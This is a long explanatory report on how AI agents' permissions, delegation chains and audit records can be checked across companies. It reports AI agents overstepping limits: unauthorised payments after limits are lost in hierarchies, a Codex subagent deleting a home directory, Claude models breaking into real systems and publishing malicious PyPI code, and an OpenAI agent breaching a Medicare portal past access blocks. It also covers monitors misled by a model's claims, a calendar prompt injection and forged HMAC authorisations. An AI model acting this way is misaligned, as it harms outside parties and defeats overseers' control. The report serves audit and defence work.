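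Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents discover each other through their "Agent Cards" and then exchange messages and tasks. An agent's owner can sign its card, but Ghosh points out that the signature doesn't cover the messages. Company B could therefore check that scout's card is genuine, but not whether the service manager had asked for the part.

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that MCP and A2A cover the two most common situations: agents communicating with tools and with other agents. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, though, the protocols standardise only broad scopes and how each side is identified. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new kind of delegation token, argues that when one agent delegates a task to another, no mechanism verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second's or records the delegation for an audit.

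Some OAuth extensions address parts of the problem. Token Exchange lets a service swap one token for another that names the person it acts for, and Rich Authorization Requests can replace a broad scope with a detailed permission. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists ten specifications as the basis for authority and delegation. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine existing standards for agents. The July draft defines no new protocol, and an IETF working group has since adopted it under the name AIMS.

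Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation to assess, so they assessed a hypothetical A2A workflow in which one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent. The workflow met none of their seven requirements, which include tracing each action to a person and keeping tamper-resistant records. Each company could verify only its immediate partner, and a withdrawal of permission at one company didn't reach the other.

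### What the logs leave out

Suppose scout orders a pump from company B. Company A's log might show that scout called a tool named "place_order" at 14:05 and received a success message. Company B's log might show a valid token and a new order. The two companies could then agree that there was an order and still not know whether scout had permission to place it.

Some platforms record more about the agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity and requires a human sponsor who is accountable for it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Entra Agent ID logs the agent's actions under that identity, but only within the organisation. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, Surapani and colleagues could trace every call to the agent's service account, but not to the person who had asked for the work.

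Logs can also omit details of the action. AIMS lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the action requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). A log that meets this minimum could show that scout placed an order, but not whether it ordered two pumps or 200. A separate IETF draft on authorisation evidence would capture these details with a signed record of the exact request, made before the agent sends it, and a second record of what the agent then sent.

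Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Poster: Towards ProofWeave* that logs may also leave out the policy version, threshold or exception in force at the time. Without these, an auditor who finds the entry "allowed" can only trust that the company applied its rules correctly.

### A minimal record

For another company to recompute a permission, the record needs eight fields. Each one answers a question that the others can't:

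| Field | What to record | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | The exact request, including quantities, prices and recipients | Did the permission cover this order, or only orders in general? |
| Actor and principal | The agent and its version, and the person or company it acted for | Who acted, and for whom? |
| Delegation chain | Every signed delegation from that person to the agent, with its limits | Did anyone pass on more authority than they had? |
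| Evidence relied on | Each statement used to justify the action, with its author's signature | Which facts made the action permitted, and who vouched for them? |
| Policy | The full text, or its hash and a stored copy | Which rules applied? |
| Evaluator version | The exact program that applied the rules, including its settings | Would another auditor get the same answer from the same documents? |
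| Time and order | The action's place in a sequence that also includes policy changes and revocations | Were the rules and delegations still in force? |
| Outcome | What the receiving system did | Did the permitted action happen, or something else? |

A JustAct payload covers the actor, the evidence and the policy, and the action's effects follow from the payload. The evaluator version, the time and the outcome have to come from other sources.

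Hashes save space, but they can't replace the originals. If the record contains only the hash of a policy and both companies have deleted the text, an auditor can't apply the rules. The same is true of confidential arguments. A hash of the price lets company A prove later what the price was, but nobody can check the price against a spending limit until company A reveals it.

### Two pumps from company B

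Suppose scout orders two drain pumps at €45 each. The companies have agreed on p7, a purchasing policy that contains this rule:

```
permitted(Order) if
    Agent says order(Order, Item, Total) and
    company_a says buyer(Manager) and
    Manager says may_spend(Planner, Item, Limit1) and
    Planner says may_spend(Agent, Item, Limit2) and
    Total ≤ Limit2 and
    Limit2 ≤ Limit1.
```

In other words, a buyer at company A may give a planning agent a spending limit for an item, and the planning agent may pass on the same limit or a lower one. The complete record for the order could look like this:

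| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | order_881: two of pump_31 at €45 each, €90 in total, for delivery to company A's workshop | Scout signs the request, and company B keeps it |
| Actor and principal | Scout, version 4.2, for company A's service manager | Company A's identity system |
| Delegation chain | The manager lets the planning agent spend up to €200 per order on pump_31. The planning agent lets scout spend up to €120. Both delegations end on 31 March | The manager and the planning agent sign their own delegations |
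| Evidence relied on | "The service manager is a buyer" | Company A signs it |
| Policy | The hash of p7, and where to find the full text | Both companies sign it |
| Evaluator version | Version 2.3, and the program's hash | Both companies agree on it |
| Time and order | Entry 5,120 in the companies' shared log, on 15 March. The companies adopted p7 in entry 4,870 | The log's operator |
| Outcome | Company B shipped two pumps on 16 March and charged €90 | Company B signs it, and company A confirms the delivery |

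An auditor first checks the signatures, which show who made each statement. Given those statements, the rule makes permitted(order_881) true, because €90 is within scout's limit of €120, which is within the planning agent's limit of €200. The auditor then reads the earlier log entries to confirm that nobody had replaced p7 or withdrawn a delegation, and compares the outcome with the request.

The record doesn't need to contain the derivation, which Appel and Felten's logic would require, because the evaluator can reproduce it from the same statements.

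Scout could also place a second €90 order. Each order would be permitted under p7, although together they cost €180. If the planning agent meant €120 as a total, the policy would need a rule that adds up all of scout's orders. The auditor would then need a complete list of them, and finding another order could reverse the verdict. The companies could avoid this by counting only orders that appear earlier in the shared log.

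Company A may also have a commercial objection to the record, because a supplier would learn from it that company A is willing to spend up to €200 on an order for which the supplier charges €90. An auditor whom both companies trust could check the limits without showing them to company B.

### Who writes the records?

Several 2026 proposals would produce parts of such a record. The five described below store signed assertions or other records of what happened, and some also keep enough information for an outsider to recompute part of a decision. Unlike Aura in 2008, none of them logs a logical derivation.

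Zhao starts from claims that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must also be obtainable.

In the paper's example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's claim becomes more precise: in March, whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm, it complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment's hash beforehand. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of approvals and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Four emails show what can happen:

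- For the first email, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a matching delivery at 10:02:15. All three logs agree, so the email met the policy.
- For the second, the agent's chat window recorded that the user had clicked to confirm, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, and the claim about March is false.
- For the third, the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its files. The verdict is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed.
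- The gateway shows a fourth email that isn't in the agent's log, although that log is signed and passes every check. Other people may have used the same account, so this is undecidable too.

The example is invented, and Zhao ran no agent. The paper's main results are proofs about what any auditor can conclude. The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may leave out actions but never invent them, and that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them.

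The proofs compare two possible histories that leave identical records. If a claim is true in one and false in the other, no rule can reliably tell from the records whether it is true. Suppose an agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In the other history, it also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both cases, so the log can't prove that every email had approval.

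Zhao derives three conditions from this:

- **Coverage:** auditors distinguish "occurrence", meaning that recorded events happened, from "completeness", meaning that nobody left any out. To support a claim about every action, an independent record must be able to reveal any action that broke the policy.
- **Authorisation:** where the policy requires a person to approve an action and its arguments, an independent record must show that approval. A confirmation that the agent logged itself isn't enough.
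- **Completeness beyond integrity:** signatures and hash chains can protect the entries that an agent submits, but they can't reveal one that it never wrote.

Zhao cites a test of the last point in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

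In a monotonic logic, new evidence can't remove the permission for scout's order, but it can refute the claim that scout had permission for all its orders in March, because somebody may find another order that lacked permission. A company with perfect records of each permission therefore still can't prove that its agent acted only with permission all month, unless someone else's records cover everything the agent did.

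Under Zhao's method, any auditor with the records can use the agreed rule to recompute the verdict on a claim. But the verdict on an email depends on whether an approval exists, not on whether the approver had the authority to give it. Zhao leaves chains of delegating agents to future work, so the method would need to be extended to handle scout's order.

### Messages that carry evidence

Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) are meant to help an agent decide whether to believe a claim from another agent. For example, agent A asks agent B for a $120 refund and says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200. A separate service, the "signer", holds the keys and keeps a log that agent A can't write to. Agent A attaches records from this log to its message. Agent B checks them and classifies each claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never classifies a claim as proven if the claim rests only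 on agent A's own report.

PCM's records must link each approval to the action it covers. Agents choose the names of their own calls, so an agent could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved" and ask Alice to approve it. An early version of PCM would have accepted her approval as proof that she had approved the refund. The current version requires three linked records: what the agent asked to do, the request sent to Alice, and her answer. Ghosh also found in tests that a receiver could accept Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one, so PCM now also checks that the approval covers the current request.

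Authority passes between agents through "grants". The signer issues the first grant in a chain only after a person has approved its exact terms, and that grant lasts at most 24 hours. An agent may pass on a narrower grant if the first one allows it, and the receiver compares the limits at every step.

PCM has no revocation. A grant stays valid until it expires, so Alice can't withdraw one she approved by mistake an hour ago. The receiver checks expiry against the time the signer signed the message, which in effect tests whether the action was permitted when taken. An auditor who checks the same message a year later will therefore reach the same answer.

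PCM accepted ten of the 712 false messages in Ghosh's tests, while plain A2A, which does not check such claims, accepted all of them. A combination of three existing methods (signed payment mandates, receipts from public logs and signed web requests) accepted 365. Two separately written PCM verifiers agreed on all 926 messages in the full set, and checking a message took about a millisecond. Ghosh devised the false messages and modelled the other methods from their specifications instead of running the real software, so the comparison may favour PCM.

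A PCM "proof" is a signed record, not a derivation, and Ghosh says that it is only as trustworthy as the signer. The receiver does check part of the permission itself, by recomputing whether each grant stays within the one before it. But if company B also had a rule that only buyers may authorise refunds, a PCM message wouldn't show whether Alice was a buyer.

### Keeping the policy for a replay

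He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a system for risky changes to computer infrastructure, such as shutting down a server. The agent can't make the change itself. It submits a request, from which the system builds a "Justification Proof" with five parts:

- the proposed change
- a snapshot of relevant facts, such as whether the server is handling traffic
- the policies that apply, with their versions
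- an assessment of the risk
- the most authority that the system may grant

Several evaluators then examine this record and sign their votes. The prototype has seven, including policy checkers, a simulator and a link to a human reviewer. A low-risk change needs three approvals and a high-risk one needs four. If the vote succeeds, the system issues a temporary credential for that one change. It stores the whole sequence from request to outcome in an "Evidence Chain".

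He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 artificial requests. Auditors could reconstruct how the system had authorised 9,991 of them. They failed on the other nine because He and Yu had deliberately removed receipts. Auditors could reconstruct 2,300 authorisations with ordinary credentials and standard audit logs, and 5,870 when the system also ran a policy check before each action. The prototype also stopped or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests, while the policy check alone let 336 through.

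These figures show that storing everything in one place makes it easier to find, but not that the decisions were right. He and Yu also chose the dangers that the system was built to catch. If the snapshot contains outdated facts, the system will accurately record a bad decision.

The name "Justification Proof" is misleading too, because the record contains the inputs to a decision, not a derivation. An auditor can recount the votes, and could rerun the automated policy checks if somebody has kept the programs, but can't rerun the human reviewer's judgement. The prototype works within one organisation, and He and Yu leave evidence spanning several organisations to future work.

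ProofWeave, the design by Lupo and colleagues, comes closer to recomputing a permission. When an agent acts, ProofWeave links the agent's stated purpose and action, the decision of the control that checked the action, and a snapshot of the policy then in force. Its Policy Replay function can later re-evaluate the decision against that snapshot. The function returns "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate", and always returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing.

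ProofWeave stores each action with its control decision from the start, so an auditor doesn't have to match them later. If separate logs contain 101 actions and 101 control decisions, an auditor may have to consider up to 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs to match them. Lupo and colleagues calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and a real log with good identifiers would need far fewer comparisons.

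In scout's case, ProofWeave could preserve p7 and let an auditor apply it again. The auditor would still have to trust the recorded facts. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger shows who submitted a record and whether anyone changed it, but not whether the record is true or whether anyone left out other events.

### The four-layer stack

Surapani and colleagues divide authorisation among four layers. The identity layer establishes who each agent is and who owns it. The delegation layer records what authority the agent received and from whom. The enforcement layer checks each call before it happens, and the audit layer stores the decisions and outcomes. Their paper reviews 89 sources and doesn't report a test of the complete design.

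They illustrate the layers with an assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a hidden sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant tries to read the salary from the personnel system and then to send an email. The enforcement layer blocks both calls because the user delegated only permission to read the calendar, so it doesn't have to detect that the sentence is an attack.

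The audit layer then stores the attempted calls, the rule that applied, the decision, and the sources that influenced the assistant. An auditor who has only this record must trust that the enforcement layer applied the recorded rule. To recompute the decision, the auditor would also need the text of the rule and the program that applied it.

Where the check takes place affects what the record can contain. A check at the mail server has access to the valid token and the outside recipient, but not to the invitation that prompted the email. A check inside the assistant's software has access to the invitation, but can't stop a call that bypasses that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using both checks. If the assistant and the mail server belonged to different companies, each company would hold only part of the explanation for the email.

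### Would the law require such a record?

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. Some agents used in areas such as recruitment, education or law enforcement may qualify, but the Act exempts many systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks. Scout's orders for spare parts would probably fall outside these rules. For systems that do qualify, three articles matter most:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works.
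- **Article 19** requires providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to do the same with the logs under their control.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of these requirements. As Zhao reports, Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Articles 19 and 26 concern the same logs, so they will have little practical effect before Article 12 applies.

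These duties alone would not produce a record from which anyone could recompute a permission. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other systems, it doesn't require the delegation chain, the text of the policy or the version of the evaluator. A provider could comply by logging "order placed, allowed". Surapani and colleagues similarly write that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, but no particular architecture.

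The logs may also be inaccessible or already deleted. Providers have to make them available to authorities, but these articles don't entitle a business partner to see them. In the dishwasher case, the customer complained six months after scout had read the record. By then, a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have started deleting them. Technical standards may add detail. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one is awaiting approval.

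The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a non-binding concept paper on the identity of AI agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, NIST observes in it that companies' audit systems weren't designed for delegation among several agents, and calls for logs that the agents can't tamper with. Another NIST draft, on AI documentation, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao notes that it therefore has no set place to describe the controls that determine whether an agent's action goes ahead.

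The contract between companies A and B would therefore have to specify the eight fields, how long each side must keep its part of the record, and who may see it.

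## When does a valid justification fail to show that an AI agent acted properly?

Suppose companies A and B keep all eight fields, and an auditor recomputes scout's permission and gets "permitted". Scout may still have acted improperly. Somebody may have altered its authority before it arrived, or the user's limits may have been lost on the way. Experiments from 2026 measured both problems.

### Valid evidence of the wrong amount

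In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) sent an invented medical claim through four parties using Google's Agent2Agent protocol. A client starts the claim, and a patient agent writes an authorisation that sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the permitted action. A hospital agent then validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides on it. They tested the code that checks these messages, not a language model's judgement.

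Each agent signs its requests with its own key. A separate code called an HMAC, computed from the message and a secret key, protects the authorisation sent with each request. Everyone who creates or checks authorisations shares that secret key.

The researchers tried 15 attacks, such as impersonating a sender, changing the amount or resending an old request. The system rejected all but one, in which the researchers added the power to approve reimbursements to what the patient agent had delegated to the hospital agent. The checking code confirmed that the right parties appeared in the right order but never compared one party's authority with the next party's, so it didn't test attenuation. The test covered one component, and an outsider without the shared key couldn't have used the gap to get a claim through the whole system.

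The hospital agent has the shared key. In a separate experiment, it raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000, computed a new HMAC and signed the request as usual. The request passed every check, including the insurance agent's. A valid HMAC shows only that somebody with the key produced the evidence. Guts and colleagues described the same weakness in 2009, using an example in which Bob can't prove who wrote a message because he and Alice share the key.

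An auditor with only this evidence would conclude that the rules permitted a claim of €9,000. Donno and colleagues suggest either keeping the originator's signature along the whole chain or having each party sign its own delegation. The record for scout's two pumps uses the second method, so the planning agent couldn't have raised the service manager's €200 limit without forging a signature.

### Limits that disappear between agents

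Authority can also grow without any attacker. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 600 office tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. In each task, the user reserves some actions for later approval, but the agents have the tools for those actions from the start. For example, one user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments but to send nothing until the user approves it. The agents have access to the tool that issues payments throughout the task.

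The researchers compared single agents, networks of equal peers, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide up the work and only the workers at the bottom use tools. These are the averages for five language models:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
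| Hierarchy with two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies didn't lose limits more often, but their workers more often took actions that the lost limits would have ruled out. Deeper hierarchies also made more handoffs and tool calls, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the difference to depth alone.

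A careful worker can hide the problem. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, lost or weakened the user's limit in 44.7% of runs, yet took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks when organised as hierarchies. When the researchers kept Sol as the leader and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, the second figure rose to 24.9%. (The first figure is less certain, because a language model judged whether a limit had survived, while fixed rules detected the unauthorised actions.)

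A worker that issues the payments can cite its supervisor's message, just as scout could cite the planning agent's message in the audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues. The message is genuine, so an auditor who checks nothing further will clear the worker. Checking back to the user's original request will show that the supervisor passed on more authority than it had.

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. In both, a separate AI agent first turns the user's request into a formal policy. In "Source", a central authority keeps this policy and checks every tool call against it. In "Chain", each agent passes the policy on with the task, and may narrow it but not widen it.

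Chain prevented every unauthorised action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what the workers would need, so they narrowed the policy too far. Source blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points, but it let some unauthorised actions through. A real user might have stopped some of those actions, because the main tests automatically approved every request for confirmation.

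Attenuation therefore rules out only one kind of error. Every delegation in a chain can be narrower than the last and still not match what the user wanted. Source avoids this by going back to the request, but that is harder between companies because company B would need to see the service manager's request or trust an authority that company A runs.

### What an agent has to remember about its authority

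As in VERA, an agent may continue after one delegation is withdrawn if it has authority from another source. A list of current permissions doesn't show whether it has another source. An export agent authorised only by a manager agent looks the same on the list as one that the organisation has also authorised directly, but only the second may continue after the organisation withdraws the manager agent's authority.

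Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, worked out how much a system must remember to get such cases right. By their definition, it may treat two histories as the same only if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. For *N* agents and one kind of permission, the approximate requirements are:

- **Without revocation:** *N* bits, one for each agent, to record whether it has authority.
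- **With revocation:** up to *N*² bits, one for each possible direct grant.

For ten agents, that means 10 bits or up to 100. The list of current permissions isn't enough. Suppose the organisation authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent 10. Each agent might also have a direct grant from someone further back in the line. There are 45 such possible grants, and none of them changes who has authority today, but any of them could later become an agent's only remaining source of authority.

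Choi and colleagues tested whether language models can keep track of 100 bits of information, which a database can easily store. They gave the models pairs of cases with identical current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. A model scored only if it got both cases right.

Four models that received a short automatic extract of the events each solved at most 2 of 16 pairs. When a trusted system also told them the correct decision, they each solved 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with the extract. The extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so reasoning from them alone could not have produced both answers.

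In another test, two models, Qwen and Gemma, kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs this way and 94 with an exact record of the grants. Gemma solved 61 and 88. A model could also keep good notes and still answer incorrectly. In the tests with expiring grants, Gemma's notes contained enough information to pass all the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

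An agent's note that it "still has permission" is weak evidence, so the system that checks its actions should keep the full set of grants. In tests, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions under advisory checks and eight under enforced checks. All eight took effect under the advisory checks and none under the enforced ones. Enforcement prevented the harm without improving the model's judgement, so an auditor assessing the agent also needs a log of refused attempts.

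### When the formal permission is too broad

People often give agents vague instructions. Laws contain vague terms too, and Esterhuyse and colleagues note that lawmakers use them deliberately, so that a judge can interpret them in a particular dispute. A program that checks permissions can't rely on a judge's later interpretation, so somebody has to turn the instruction into a definite rule beforehand.

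In MasDrift, the agent that does this writes one rule for each tool. The rule describes which uses are within scope and when the user allows them. The checker gives each tool call two scores:

| Score | Is the call within scope? | When does the user allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Now |
| 1 | Uncertain | After approval |
| 2 | No | Never |

The checker acts on the higher score, allowing the call at 0, asking the user at 1 and refusing at 2. For the supplier payments, reading the list should score 0 and issuing a payment should score 1. If the translation wrongly allows payments now, the checker will let them through, and any auditor who reruns it will get the same answer.

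Xu and colleagues report that the translated policies distinguished required from reserved work with 97.7% to 99.2% accuracy. But the users in their study always stated the limits explicitly. If a service manager tells an agent to "sort out the customer's dishwasher", the translator has to guess whether that includes ordering a €400 motor.

Sometimes nobody translates the request into specific permissions, and the agent gets broad access. Xu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI found that the agent had been running with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. A check against the technical permissions would have passed the deletion.

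If a justification includes the user's original words, an auditor can compare them with the formal rule and see who or what made the rule too broad. The delegation chain in the eight-field record should therefore begin with the user's request, not just its translation into a formal rule.

### Genuine statements that mislead

In JustAct, a statement is its author's subjective assertion. A verdict of "permitted" therefore means that the action was permitted if the statements were true.

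A genuine statement can also be the product of deception. Suppose company A's agent tells customer 123 that it can't repair her dishwasher unless she shares her entire purchase history, although it needs only the model number. She signs her consent, and scout reads the history. The consent passes every test because nothing in the payload shows what the agent told her.

The record at least identifies the customer as the author, so the auditor knows whom to ask. The companies could also require every consent to include the exact text the customer saw. That would expose a misleading written request, but not a misleading phone call.

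### The simulation that was connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a secret. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

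In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malicious code on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

No justification system was in use, but we can ask what one would have recorded. There are three premises that a justification might have relied on:

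| Premise | Who could vouch for it | What the record would have contained |
|---|---|---|
| The test has no internet access | Whoever set up the test | A statement to that effect, which was false |
| The test covers this system | Whoever set up the test | No statement |
| The owner lets the model enter | PyPI or the security company | No statement |

If the agreement allowed any attack inside a simulation, the first premise would have been enough to give the model a valid justification for a real break-in. The auditor could still have traced the mistake to one false statement and its author.

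If the agreement had required the owner's signed permission for every system, the model couldn't have assembled a valid payload. The test could still have been practical, because its organisers could have signed for the machines they had set up themselves.

Such a requirement might also have helped during the test. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

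### Did the model believe its own premise?

A justification would not have shown whether Mythos 5 really thought it was in a simulation. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

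The researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to other copies of the same model. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only 1% of them that way.

They also reran the point at which the model was about to commit to uploading the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from 11% to about 88%, but it acted against the target about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

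The model's explanations could also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and found they would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A justification should therefore take its premises from someone in a position to know, not from the agent's description of its own surroundings.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

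JustAct checks each action using that action's own payload. Suppose company A lets scout prepare and approve invoices, but doesn't want it to approve an invoice it prepared itself. Scout's preparation and approval of the same invoice could each pass separately. Esterhuyse and colleagues leave open how policies could express that one action rules out another.

The companies could set up a register that signs statements such as "scout did not prepare invoice 40", and require that statement for the approval. But the register would then also have to stop scout from preparing that invoice later, which takes the kind of coordination that JustAct tries to minimise.

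Mythos 5 took many small steps, such as trying different email providers and looking for a phone number. In one rerun, the researchers asked why it was continuing if the target might be real. It replied that registering a throwaway account wasn't itself the harmful act. Judging each step separately would make that answer look better than it was.

The model's own progress also made it less likely to keep to its limits. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Limits can therefore become less effective within a single agent, as well as between agents in a hierarchy.

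An auditor who has all the steps in order can reconstruct the plan even if each step was permitted. The reconstruction may show that the companies need a new rule, but it doesn't change the earlier verdicts from permitted to prohibited.

### Records that nobody examined

A log can't show actions that nobody recorded, and even a complete log is of little use until somebody searches it properly. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company discovered that its search had missed another group of transcripts from runs with internet access. That group contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

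Formal justifications could make such searches more reliable. A program could list every action whose payload lacks the system owner's permission, without interpreting what the model wrote. It would still miss actions the agent took outside the justification system.

### Duties left undone

JustAct can prohibit an action but can't require one by a deadline, so an agent that does nothing always follows the rules. Policies can express some duties as conditions, such as requiring a hospital to obtain consent before it can read a scan. But a duty to report a mistake arises after the action, when there may be no further permission to withhold.

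The audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues can attach a promise with a deadline to a permission, such as a promise to pay for a beer within a day. Esterhuyse and colleagues are working on a version of JustAct with more general duties. Actions would create and change these duties, and agents would need protection from punishment for breaching duties they didn't know about.

As with permissions, proof that somebody sent a report on time is final, but a single email can overturn a finding that nobody did.

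### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia shows why duties matter. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, which somebody had asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another institute.
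- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the vulnerability.

The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response.

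According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records.

A justification record might have contained the research request and OpenAI's permission to use public websites. If OpenAI's policy covered only which websites an agent could contact, not what it did there, the break-in could have looked like a series of permitted web requests. A rule requiring the server owner's permission would have exposed the problem, because Services Australia had never allowed the agent to run instructions on its server.

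The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, records that the agent reportedly bypassed the portal's repeated access blocks. An agent that chooses its own evidence could leave those blocks out, so an auditor would also need the portal's logs.

JustAct would have faced a more basic obstacle, because OpenAI and Services Australia had no agreement about this agent. OpenAI could have checked the agent against its own rules, but a favourable verdict wouldn't have bound the agency.

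A record of the agent's permissions also would not have shown whether OpenAI reported the breach in time. That depends on who had a duty to report, who had to receive the report and when the reporting period began. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email if the period began when it documented the incident, or 83 days if the period began with the breach.

Who receives a report also matters. An auditor who asked the agency's security team on the morning of 11 September might have concluded that OpenAI had reported nothing, although the email was already in the inbox. Whether the email fulfilled a duty to notify "the government" would depend on whether delivery to that inbox counted as notice.
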